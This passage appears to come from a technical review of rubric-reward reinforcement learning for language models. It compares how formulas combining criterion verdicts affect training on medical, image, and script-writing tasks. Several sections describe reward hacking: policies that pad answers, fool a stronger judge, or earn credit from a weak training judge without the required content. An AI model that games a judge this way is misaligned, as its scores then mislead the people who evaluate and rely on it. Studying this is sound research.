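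A multiple-choice test scores only the option that the policy finally picks, so false asides and padding don't lower the score. A policy that brings up more relevant facts may therefore choose the right option more often but also make more false statements in free answers. The rubric-free judges' ratings fit this account, since completeness rose while factual correctness fell. Longer answers might also help on the tests by giving the policy more room to work through a question before it chooses, although none of these experiments isolates that effect.

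Differences between the policies may also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues trained an older model, and neither they nor Hou and colleagues report both MedQA scores and rubric-free ratings for the same policy. It is possible that the policy in the audit would have gained nothing on MedQA, or that the Qwen3 policies would have done better with rubric-free judges.

Outside medicine, comparisons without a rubric have sometimes favoured the trained policy. On Arena-Hard-v2, a chat benchmark that compares answers in pairs and adjusts for style, ordinary rubric training raised the win rate of Qwen3-4B from 7.9% to 20.8% and that of Qwen3-14B from 21.1% to 49.9%. But judges on this benchmark can also be wrong, and *Checking the Checkers* describes a policy that won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons with outputs that also fooled the stronger judge meant to catch such behaviour.

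Human raters provide better evidence. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained to write research plans, using rubrics that a language model extracted from published papers. Machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the study, preferred the trained model's plans to the untrained model's for 70% of the research goals. The training judge was a frozen copy of the untrained model, so a judge doesn't have to be stronger than the model being trained to produce gains that people recognise.

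In early experiments, this training also made the plans much longer, so Goel and colleagues set a strict length limit on the final plan. They also credited a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, one of which was that it have no overlooked flaws. The medical policy in the audit could write up to 2,000 tokens, and little of the weight in its rubrics was for avoiding errors. Either difference could explain why the experts preferred the trained model's plans while the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers. The task may matter too, because a research plan probably contains fewer checkable facts than a medical answer.

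## Experiments that change how criterion scores are combined

The way scores are combined is the easiest of the four possible causes to test, because researchers can keep the same prompts, rubrics, judge and model and change only the formula that turns verdicts into a reward. Tyagi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind. They trained three models on their dataset of questions about images and three on HealthBench, using four rewards for each and averaging three runs per reward. GPT-5.4-nano judged the responses during training, and the stronger GPT-5.4-mini graded the final policies.

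### Four rewards for the same verdicts

The all-or-nothing reward gives 1 point to a response that meets every required criterion and 0 to any other. On HealthBench, it gives the point only for a perfect score. The static weighted sum is the usual reward. The category-balanced reward sorts the criteria into categories such as truthfulness or completeness and averages the share of weight earned in each. Every category in a prompt's rubric then counts equally, however many criteria it contains. The fourth reward, which Tyagi and colleagues call POW3R, starts from the balanced version and shifts weight within each category towards the criteria on which responses differ.

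| Model and test | Untrained | All-or-nothing | Static sum | Category-balanced | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 42.6 | 42.8 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 46.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | 34.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 28.0 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 27.8 | 27.9 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
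| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 24.3 | 24.2 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

The all-or-nothing reward had almost no effect, even though the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B already met every required criterion on 14.7% of the image prompts. If every prompt had that chance of success, 92% of groups of 16 responses would contain at least one success. But the successes probably cluster on easy prompts, where most responses in a group succeed, while groups on harder prompts contain none. Judge errors also do more damage under this reward, because one wrong verdict on a required criterion can turn a 1 into a 0. The training judge disagreed with a stronger reference judge on 8.6% of verdicts.

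The other three rewards ranked in the same order in all six comparisons. On average, balancing the categories added 1.0 point to the static sum's score, and reweighting added another 1.2. On the image prompts, the test score is itself a static weighted sum, so training with two other formulas produced a higher static sum than training on that sum directly. This supports the argument that the best weights for grading an answer aren't necessarily the best for training a policy.

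The differences are small compared with the room left for improvement. On the image prompts, the static sum closed 8% of Qwen3-VL-4B's headroom and the reweighted reward closed 11%. Tyagi and colleagues average three runs for each result but don't report how much the runs varied. Still, six comparisons came out in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence if the runs were independent.

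Averaged over six outside tests of visual reasoning, object recognition and instruction following, the rewards again ranked in the same order for all three image-trained models, but reweighting led balancing by only about a third of a point. Reweighting also produced the highest share of image prompts with every required criterion met. For Qwen3-VL-4B, that share was 20.2%, compared with 17.9% under the static sum. On HealthBench, where a difference of 0.2 points is a single conversation, reweighting produced the largest number of perfect scores for only one of the three models.

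### How the reweighting works

After each pass through the training data, POW3R calculates how much the verdicts on each criterion varied among the 16 responses. It turns this into a factor that multiplies the criterion's original weight the next time the prompt appears. With p as the pass rate, the steps are

g = √(p(1 − p) + 0.0001),

target = ½ + ½ · g / (weighted average of g in the category), limited to the range 0.67 to 1.5,

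new factor = 0.8 · old factor + 0.2 · target.

The following example has two criteria in one category with equal weights. Half the responses meet one criterion, and none meets the other.

| Step | Met by half | Met by none |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the verdicts, g | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Divided by the category average | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Averaged with 1 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Limited to 0.67–1.5 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
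| Factor after one update, starting from 1 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Share of the category's weight | 54% | 46% |

Each category keeps its share of the total reward, so the reweighting moves points only within a category. If the pass rates stayed the same, repeated updates would bring the split to 69% and 31%. The limits and gradual updates keep one unusual group from changing the weights much.

Nothing is lost on the never-met criterion, because it had no effect on the update anyway. The criterion that half the responses meet now counts for more relative to mixed criteria in other categories. When Tyagi and colleagues applied the method to responses from untrained models, the share of weight on criteria without a signal fell by 8 percentage points on the image prompts and 12 on HealthBench. The standard deviation of the rewards within a group also rose by 25–37%, but GRPO divides by the standard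 deviation, so a wider spread changes the update only if it also changes the relative rewards of the responses or separates responses that would otherwise tie.

POW3R favours criteria that the policy can learn now, which aren't necessarily the hard ones. Under a static sum, the own term of a criterion that half the responses meet is already 4.3 times as large as that of an equally weighted criterion that one response in 16 meets. If these are the only two criteria in a category, POW3R gradually raises the ratio to 6.1. A difficult criterion that has just produced its first success therefore has even less influence relative to one that is halfway learned.

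The method also can't separate real variation from judge error. If the training judge's 8.6% disagreement rate came from random mistakes, a criterion that no response truly meets would have a spread of 0.28, more than half the maximum of 0.5. POW3R would then leave too much weight on that criterion. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judge errors would affect where the method moves weight.

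### An early lead that the method doesn't explain

On the image prompts, Qwen3-VL-4B reached a validation score of 46 by step 83 with reweighting, step 249 with the static sum and step 332 with category balancing. Tyagi and colleagues describe such differences as a 2.5- to 4-fold reduction in training steps.

However, this early lead is hard to reconcile with the description of the method. All factors start at 1 and change only after a full pass through the data. Until then, the reweighted reward is identical to the category-balanced one. The stated batch settings allow at most 32 prompts per step, so one pass through the 8,000 training prompts takes at least 250 steps. The two rewards should therefore still have been the same at step 83, but by then the reweighted run had passed 46 and the balanced run had not reached 45.

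Either the implementation updates the factors more often than the paper describes, or something other than the reweighting produced the early lead, such as chance differences between runs. The lead of more than a point at step 83 is at least as large as the final difference of 0.9 on the test prompts, so it is also uncertain whether the reweighting caused the final difference for this model. If the factors update only as often as the paper describes, each could change at most twice before its last use in a run of 664 steps, which would keep all factors between 0.88 and 1.18. The reported factors did stay close together, with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 within each category.

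HealthBench is a better test because it has at most 4,500 training prompts in this setup, so the factors had time to change more often. Reweighting had its largest advantage over balancing there, 2.2 points for Qwen3-4B, but its advantages for the other two models were 0.8 and 1.0 points, no larger than on the image prompts. The benefit of balancing is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on the factors changing.

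### Whether the gaps between categories narrow

Training becomes more even only if the neglected categories gain more than the others, which a higher total doesn't show. Tyagi and colleagues plot validation scores by category for Qwen3-VL-4B on the image prompts. The reweighted reward produces the highest scores in all six categories throughout training. Its advantage is larger in visual perception, visual reasoning, truthfulness, completeness and instruction following than in writing style, where scores under the three rewards stay within about a point of each other.

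The method therefore seems to raise scores in all the categories, not only those that lag behind. The paper shows these results as curves without a table of values, so it is hard to tell whether the gap between the best and worst categories changed. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* found a similarly broad effect across difficulty levels with a method that also adjusts for how informative each criterion is.

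Tyagi and colleagues attribute the small differences in style to the untrained model already meeting most of the style criteria. But the style scores read off their chart are roughly 0.46 to 0.50, about the same as in the other categories. The style verdicts may therefore vary little because some criteria are almost always met and others never are.

Category balancing greatly increases the weight of small categories such as style, which accounts for 2.8% of the criteria in the image dataset and less than 2% of the weight. If a rubric has one style criterion worth 2 points and 26 points spread over three other categories, balancing raises the style criterion's share from 7% to 25%. Even so, the category curves show only a weak response in style. A larger share can't help much if the responses in a group rarely differ on style.

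### Training on one class of criteria at a time

Another option is to train on one class at a time instead of adding the classes' scores together. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, from researchers at Amazon and the University of California, San Diego, does this with HealthBench's five axes as the classes. The first pass through the data rewards only completeness. The next passes reward accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality in turn, and then the cycle repeats.

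The paper compares this method with a static weighted sum on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over five seeds.

| Policy | Static sum | Alternating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 | +0.011 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 | +0.026 |

Alternating training scored higher than the static sum at every model size, and also in single comparisons using Llama and Mistral models and two variants of GRPO. Each training step took roughly half as long because the judge had fewer criteria to check. Most of the improvement still came from rubric training itself. Training with the static sum raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.17 from 0.58, and alternating added another 0.01. For the 14B model, the paper gives two standard errors, 0.18 and 1.67 points. If the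 larger one is correct, chance could account for that model's gain of 2.6 points.

The case for the method is that a policy trained on a fixed sum may sacrifice accuracy for completeness, which is easier. The experiments don't test this, because the paper reports only total scores after training and no results by class. Accuracy might have risen, stayed level or fallen under either reward. For the trade-off, the paper cites 2023 work by Wu and colleagues on detailed human feedback.

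Before training, the weighted-sum reward had a variance of 0.10 within a response group, while the single-class rewards ranged from 0.16 to 0.20. A short proof shows that averaging scores that aren't perfectly correlated produces a less variable score. The researchers conclude that the sum gives the policy a weaker signal. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so lower variance doesn't by itself produce a smaller update. Accuracy and completeness also had nearly the same variance, 0.17 and 0.18, so their variances give no reason to expect the policy to learn one more slowly than the other.

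The audit by Mahmoud and colleagues is better evidence for the trade-off, because judges working without a rubric rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate. But the rubrics used in training also put little weight on avoiding errors, so the weighted sum may not have caused the trade-off.

Alternating may also help because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a single class in each stage, so every class gets a full-sized update in its turn, even if it carries little of the rubric's total weight. This resembles category balancing spread out over time. GDPO, a 2026 method by Liu and colleagues with a similar aim, normalises each reward separately before adding them.

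The order of the classes also affected the result. A search that trains briefly on each class, then trains in full on the one that gives the best score, raised Qwen3-4B from 0.712 under random fixed orders to as much as 0.746. The search used each class three times in 15 stages, as a fixed cycle would, so only the order changed. However, the paper describes no validation set apart from the 1,000 test conversations. If the search chose its classes using those conversations, the score of 0.746 is too high.

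The choice of judge affected scores more than the choice of formula. In the main experiments, Qwen3-32B provided the training reward and scored the final responses. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B with a 4-billion-parameter judge, that judge scored the static-sum policy at 0.85 and the alternating policy at 0.84, while Qwen3-32B scored them at 0.63 and 0.66. Training with the 32B judge instead raised the static-sum policy's score from 0.63 to 0.69, about twice the gain from alternating.

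### Making some criteria essential

In a weighted sum, a response can make up for a serious failure by meeting enough minor criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by dividing each rubric into essential and additional criteria. The work, done at Huawei, concerns questions about images, such as maths problems with diagrams. For these, an essential criterion might require the correct final answer, and an additional one might require a correct intermediate step.

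A judge or a short program scores each criterion from 0 to 1. A response gets no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more of them. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted sum of its scores on all criteria, both essential and additional.

Yu and colleagues compared their full method with training that rewards only the final answer. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and averaged its scores on 15 outside benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5.

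| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric with essential criteria | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 |

These benchmarks have known answers, so the gains are more trustworthy than scores from a training judge, although Yu and colleagues also used the benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint of each run. But the comparison doesn't show that the gate caused the gains, because the full method also uses a rubric where the baseline has none, a specially trained judge, programs that check some criteria, and a rescaling of scores within each group. The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, change only how the judge works, and none replaces the gate with an ordinary weighted sum.

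The gate also introduces a risk that Yu and colleagues don't discuss. If every response in a group scores 0 on an essential criterion, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group. Under a weighted sum, it could still learn the additional criteria. Their selection of training prompts doesn't prevent this. They kept prompts on which at least one of eight responses from the untrained model completely failed an essential criterion, including prompts on which all eight failed.

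The risk grows with the number of essential criteria. Suppose a response meets each one half the time, independently of the others. The chance that no response in a group of eight meets all the essential criteria is then 10% with two criteria and 60% with four. Rubrics average only about three criteria in the data that Yu and colleagues drew from their training prompts to train the judge, so the problem may be mild there. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used have about 26 criteria per prompt, and marking even a quarter of those as essential could remove the signal from most groups.

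Partial credit can reduce the risk because Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within the group before applying the gate. If several responses transcribe a sign badly and score from 0.1 to 0.4, rescaling raises the best of them to 0.5, just enough to pass the gate if this is the only essential criterion. In a group of good responses, rescaling can make the gate harder to pass. If scores on each of two essential criteria range from 0.90 to 0.99, a response with 0.95 on both drops to 0.78 on both. It then counts as only partly meeting two essential criteria and gets no reward. Both examples assume that the threshold for rescaling is 0.5, the same as the cutoff below which a score counts as a failure.

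### The fever example under other formulas

The example about a child's fever shows how much the choice of formula matters when the four responses and their verdicts stay the same. Responses A and B mention fluids (M1) and rest (M2), C gives only the correct dose (H), and D mentions only fluids. For the formulas that need categories, M1 and M2 belong to home care and H belongs to dosing. The last three columns give, for each criterion, the total advantage of the responses that meet it.

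| Formula | Rewards of A, B, C, D | M1 | M2 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static weighted sum | 4, 4, 3, 2 | +0.30 | +1.81 | −0.30 |
| Category-balanced | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | −0.58 | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| Alternating, home-care stage | 1, 1, 0, 0.5 | +1.51 | +1.81 | −1.51 |
| Alternating, dosing stage | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1.73 | −1.15 | +1.73 |
| H essential | 0, 0, 3, 0 | −1.73 | −1.15 | +1.73 |

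Balancing the categories gives the correct dose a positive signal. In this rubric, it has the same effect as raising the weight of H from 3 to 4, above the threshold of 10/3. It also slightly suppresses M1, because D, the worst response, is one of the three that mention fluids. This matters little, since three quarters of the responses already meet M1.

The result depends on how the criteria are sorted into categories. If all three belonged to a single category, such as completeness, balancing would change nothing and H would remain suppressed at −0.30. POW3R's reweighting would then lower H slightly, to −0.36, because it gives more weight to M2, whose verdicts are more evenly split. If H has a category to itself, the reweighting doesn't change any of the three signals. POW3R's weights depend on how much the verdicts on each criterion vary, but not on which other criteria the same responses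 meet. It can therefore move weight away from saturated and never-met criteria, but it isn't designed to help suppressed ones.

Alternating training doesn't remove the conflict either. The home-care stage discourages the correct dose more strongly than the static sum does, and the dosing stage then reinforces that dose. If the policy didn't change between stages, the signals would add up to +0.22 for H and −0.22 for M1, the same signs as under category balancing. But the policy does change, so a response like C might become rare during the home-care stage and no longer appear when the dosing stage begins. This may be one reason the order of the classes matters.

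Making H essential gives it a strong positive signal but discourages both home-care criteria, because all three responses that mention fluids or rest lack the dose. Response A is better than D, but both now score 0. This effect may be temporary, because once two responses in a group give the correct dose and one of them also mentions fluids, that one scores 5 and the other scores 3, and the policy can start to learn M1 again.

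### Criteria that no formula can reach

If response C were missing from the group, H would be a never-met criterion, and no formula in the table could teach the policy to give the correct dose. This limit applies to averages, products and gates as well as weighted sums, because they are all calculated from the same verdicts.

The formulas would still affect the other criteria. The static sum and the category-balanced reward would continue to reinforce mentions of fluids and rest, while a gate on H would stop all learning from the group. POW3R would reduce the weight of H if the category also contained mixed criteria, but never below 0.67 times its original value before rescaling. Tyagi and colleagues describe this minimum as a way to keep such criteria active, but it has no effect until at least one response meets the criterion.

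At that point, the formula matters again. In the example, the first correct dose appears in a response that lacks everything else. Training with the static sum makes this response less likely, while training with the balanced reward or the gate makes it more likely. Changing the formula can therefore keep training from suppressing a rare success, but the model has to produce that success first.

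## Experiments that change which criteria are rewarded

If training neglects accuracy and brevity because most of a rubric's weight rewards added content, changing what the rubric rewards should reduce the neglect, even with the same prompts, judge and training rule.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compared several ways of doing this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model Mahmoud and colleagues used, on medical prompts from the same public collection. They describe the usual rubric reward as measuring recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer contains. Their own reward, FORK, also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

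To calculate precision, a language model first splits the answer into sentences. For each criterion the answer meets, the judge picks out the sentences that help to meet it, and these sentences divide one point of credit equally. Three sentences that make the same point therefore get a third of a point each, while one sentence that serves two criteria can collect credit from both. The judge then sets a minimum credit, and sentences that reach it count as necessary. It also checks whether each sentence is factually correct. The reward combines the two measures:

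precision = sentences that are necessary and correct / all sentences,

reward = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall).

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and a larger β gives recall more influence. Suppose a ten-sentence answer earns 60% of the rubric weight and four of its sentences are necessary and correct. Its recall is 60%, its precision is 40%, and its reward is 0.48. Adding five sentences, only one of them necessary and correct, might raise recall to 65%, but it would lower precision to 33% and the reward to 0.44. Under a static weighted sum, the same addition would raise the reward from 0.60 to 0.65.

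Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with two simpler changes. One adds the same two criteria to every rubric. The response must contain no padding or repetition, and every claim must be correct and supported. The other change has a language model raise the weights of the absence criteria already in the rubric. GPT-5.4 graded the trained policies.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Factual correctness, 1–7 | Length in characters |
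|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 4.90 | 2,432 |
| Static weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.77 | 9,195 |
| Two universal criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.76 | 8,457 |
| Heavier absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | not reported | 9,106 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 4.81 | 3,533 |
| FORK, β = 1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% | not reported | about 4,400 |

Reweighting alone made answers only 1% shorter than under the static sum, and precision was slightly lower. A heavier weight can strengthen a ban already in the rubric, but it can't penalise an error or digression that the rubric's writer didn't foresee. The paper doesn't report how much the weights rose or how often this policy met the absence criteria, so the policy may have learned some of the bans without becoming more precise overall.

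The universal criteria cover unforeseen errors and padding, yet they shortened answers by only 8% and did not change factual correctness. One likely reason is that a single bad sentence fails an answer on these criteria. In a sample of 40, the untrained model's answers had about 18 sentences each. If each sentence had an independent 95% chance of being correct, 40% of these answers would contain no error. At the length that the static sum produces, only about 3% would. Under a strict judge, the criterion on errors would then never be met in most groups. By contrast, FORK's precision rises with each false or useless sentence that the policy leaves out.

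Another of their runs supports this explanation. The judge graded directly whether each sentence was necessary and correct, without the credit system, and the reward combined the result with recall as FORK does. Precision reached 47.7% and length fell to 4,312 characters, although the two requirements were nearly the same as in the universal criteria. But those requirements also had much more influence on the reward than two items have in a long rubric, so the sentence-by-sentence grading may not be the only cause of these changes.

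The formula used to combine precision and recall also matters. Taking their plain average produced even higher precision, 55.3%, but recall fell to 26.2%, not far above the untrained model's. Measuring precision therefore seems to make the answers more precise, while the formula determines how much recall falls as a result.

Ryu and colleagues report separate results for presence and absence criteria but don't break them down further. The static sum raised the share of presence criteria met from 20.3% to 35.3% and lowered the share of absence criteria met from 40.4% to 37.2%. Adding the universal criteria lowered the absence figure further, to 34.0%. FORK with β = 1.25 raised both shares above the untrained model's levels, to 34.9% for presence and 42.9% for absence.

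FORK prevented most of the decline in factual correctness, but the policy trained with it was no more accurate than the untrained model. Outside medicine, FORK also improved coverage less than the static sum did. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, FORK raised recall from 48.3% to 58.9%, while the static sum raised it to 64.4%.

The precision scores favour a policy trained to raise precision. In comparisons without a rubric, GPT-5.4 preferred FORK's answers to the untrained model's on 68.0% of the medical prompts, and preferred the static sum's answers to the untrained model's on 3.1%. But these win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. A variant of FORK with prompt-specific precision criteria won 20.7% of its comparisons under one set of instructions and 88.6% under another. FORK won most of its comparisons under both sets.

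### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* removes a new random selection of 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. It doesn't change the wording or weights of the criteria. All responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric, so the method needs no extra calls to it.

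The experiments trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, also graded the policies on two outside benchmarks. The proxy–gold gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's score. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. The two measures are often close because the training judge rarely rejects a criterion that the stronger judge marks as met.

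With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240. It then declined while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points over the run. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600, first with the full rubric and then with half the criteria hidden.

| Benchmark and policy | Stronger judge's score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim fraction |
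|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 28.2 → 30.1 | 40.3 → 38.4 | 40.4 → 37.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 23.2 → 26.2 | 46.9 → 44.4 | 47.1 → 41.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 16.3 → 16.3 | 50.0 → 52.5 | 57.6 → 55.3 |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 50.4 → 57.4 | 37.2 → 29.5 | 37.3 → 29.5 |
| ResearchQA, 4B | 41.6 → 43.7 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 46.7 → 43.4 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 34.4 → 37.8 | 48.1 → 43.9 | 48.3 → 44.1 |

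Hiding criteria reduced the overclaim fraction in all six comparisons and the gap in five. The medical gains are uncertain because the researchers repeated only one setting, the 4B medical run with half the criteria hidden, and its score fell from 26.2 (the figure in the table) to 23.1, about the same as the run with the full rubric. The 7-point gain for the 8B science policy is harder to attribute to chance.

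Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. The stronger judge's score for the 8B science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Peak scores with and without dropout differed by about two points in science and were almost equal in medicine. A developer who regularly checked the policy with a stronger judge could therefore get much of the benefit by stopping training early.

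*Rubric Dropout* reports results by type of criterion. For the 8B science policy at step 600, the stronger judge's pass rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9% on criteria that require a comparison and from 52.4% to 64.8% on those that require stating limitations, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% on those that require examples. In medicine, the pass rate for context awareness rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, while communication barely changed. In the 4B model, context awareness rose by only half a percentage point. The pass rate on criteria that require citations stayed at 0.5% in the science runs, as expected, because the policy almost never produces citations.

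### Why hiding criteria might help

The proposed explanation is that no single criterion is reliably rewarded. Suppose one response is 10 points ahead of its group because of a single criterion, and another is 10 points ahead because of ten criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 5 points. But the first lead is always either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.6, so the response that is better on more criteria is rewarded more consistently.

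The researchers present this as an unconfirmed intuition, and it works better for a shortcut on one prompt than for a general habit. If a habit such as ending every answer with a bulleted summary satisfies a criterion on hundreds of prompts, the noise from hiding that criterion on some of them largely averages out.

Hiding criteria can also change which responses GRPO reinforces on average. In the example about a child's fever, response C is the only one with the correct dose (H), but it doesn't mention fluids (M1) or rest (M2). The actual method wouldn't hide any criteria when there are only three, but the example shows the effect of hiding one.

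| Hidden criterion | Rewards of A, B, C, D | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 3, 2 | −0.30 |
| M1 | 2, 2, 3, 0 | +1.15 |
| M2 | 2, 2, 3, 2 | +1.73 |
| H | 4, 4, 0, 2 | −1.51 |

If each criterion is equally likely to be hidden, the average advantage of response C is +0.46, so training on average reinforces the correct dose instead of discouraging it. The average is positive because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small when M2 is hidden and large when H is hidden. Without that division, the average would stay negative. Dropout may therefore reinforce some criteria that training would otherwise suppress, even when the judge makes no mistakes, although the experiments don't test this.

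Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, at least one still counts 75% of the time. Block Dropout, a variant in the same paper, groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. In the six main comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than hiding criteria separately and lowered the overclaim fraction by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The largest score gain came from the second pair of 4B medical runs, but in the first pair Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

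The same paper tested a version of POW3R, the reward that shifts weight towards criteria on which responses differ. Training with it gave a score of 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 28.2 for the full rubric with fixed weights, and a slightly higher overclaim fraction. This is weak evidence against POW3R, because the tested version lacked the original's categories and gradual updates, and the score difference is smaller than the one between the two 4B runs.

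### Replacing criteria as the policy improves

Training two copies of the same policy on different criteria tests the rubric's content more directly. *RARE* did this for video scripts. Each of its three video types had a shared rubric of six criteria, which GPT-5.4 revised after seeing recent scripts. Just before the first revision took effect, *RARE* split training into two branches with the same starting checkpoint, optimizer state and prompt order. One branch kept the old rubric, and the other used the revised one.

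GPT-5.4 then graded both branches on 596 test requests, using 12 fixed metrics. Averaged over the three video types, the branches trained with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher out of 100 after five steps and 0.79 points higher after twenty. The results include only total scores. Because only the rubric differed, the comparison is good evidence that new criteria can improve training, but the advantage is small and comes from one pair of branches per video type. GPT-5.4 also wrote the revisions, so the new criteria may partly reflect what GPT-5.4 tends to score highly.

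Repeated revisions of the shared rubrics added 1.08 points over full training runs. Revising each prompt's own rubric worked better. In these revisions, *RARE* replaces only saturated criteria, so it loses no current signal, and each new criterion targets a difference between the eight scripts in the group.

In one case, all eight scripts included the elements the user had requested for a ghost story. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its earlier clues. One script kept full marks, while another got zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

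The researchers compared replacements that reward a desired quality and replacements that give full marks when a flaw is absent. The scores below are averages over four training runs per method.

| Rubric for each prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| Replacements reward desired qualities | 73.96 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.63 |
| Replacements penalise flaws | 75.80 |

The flaw-based replacements are absence criteria, and they helped here, whereas putting heavier weights on existing absence criteria did little for Ryu and colleagues. This is probably because GPT-5.4 chose flaws it had just seen in the policy's own scripts. In 78.2% of updates, the new flaw-based criteria separated scripts that had tied on the old criteria, compared with 67.5% for criteria that reward desired qualities.

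*RARE* reports final scores for each of 12 metrics. The flaw-based version improved on the fixed rubric in all four groups of metrics: fulfilling the request, narrative coherence, suitability for filming and dramatic effect. Human raters also preferred its scripts in 38 of 60 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine.

### Rewriting criteria that a judge credits too easily

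A criterion can also be worth changing because its wording makes undeserved credit easy to earn. *MetaRubric* measured this problem with a content-deletion test on 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 deleted everything a chosen criterion required from each response and left the general remarks. As a control, it made a second copy of each response that kept the required content but left out some general remarks.

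| Training judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without general remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content made surprisingly little difference to the credit responses received, especially for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the original responses may not have deserved credit, and GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content. Even so, a policy trained with these judges would often lose no reward by leaving out content the rubric requires.

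*MetaRubric* changes the reward in several ways at once. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports that content with evidence, and only the lowest score counts. During training, a language model also periodically rewrites ambiguous criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts a rewrite only if the judge then agrees more closely with a reference panel and a separate review finds the meaning unchanged.

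The method also changes the criteria's weights. It groups criteria by importance and by whether they depend on a particular fact in the prompt. If the policy fails one group more often than average, the method raises that group's weights, but never enough for an optional criterion to outweigh an essential one of the same type.

The scores below are for Qwen3-4B on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard.

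| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.83 |
| Ordinary GRPO, fixed rubric | 10.56 |
| MetaRubric, original criteria and weights frozen | about 9.85 |
| Retraining with the final MetaRubric rubric | 9.04 |
| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 |

Using the final rubric from the start worked much less well than letting the rubric change during training, and scored below ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. The researchers suggest that criteria suited to the end of training provide a different signal at the beginning. For example, the starting policy might never meet criteria rewritten for an advanced policy. The researchers didn't measure how often the starting policy met the final criteria, so this explanation is untested.

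Each result comes from a single training run, and the paper reports benchmark totals, not results for each criterion. The advantage over ordinary GRPO isn't clearly due to better criteria, because Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, scored 13.28 without MetaRubric's changes to the rubric. On a second benchmark, of questions about dental X-rays, the full method again scored much higher than retraining with the final rubric (26.35 against 21.78).

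### When new criteria don't help

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason to add missing criteria. They prove that the update under a fixed rubric can differ from the update under the true reward by at most an amount proportional to the total weight of the criteria the rubric leaves out. Their method compares responses from the current policy and an earlier version, and typically adds about eight criteria per prompt. They report benchmark totals up to 8% higher than with fixed rubrics.

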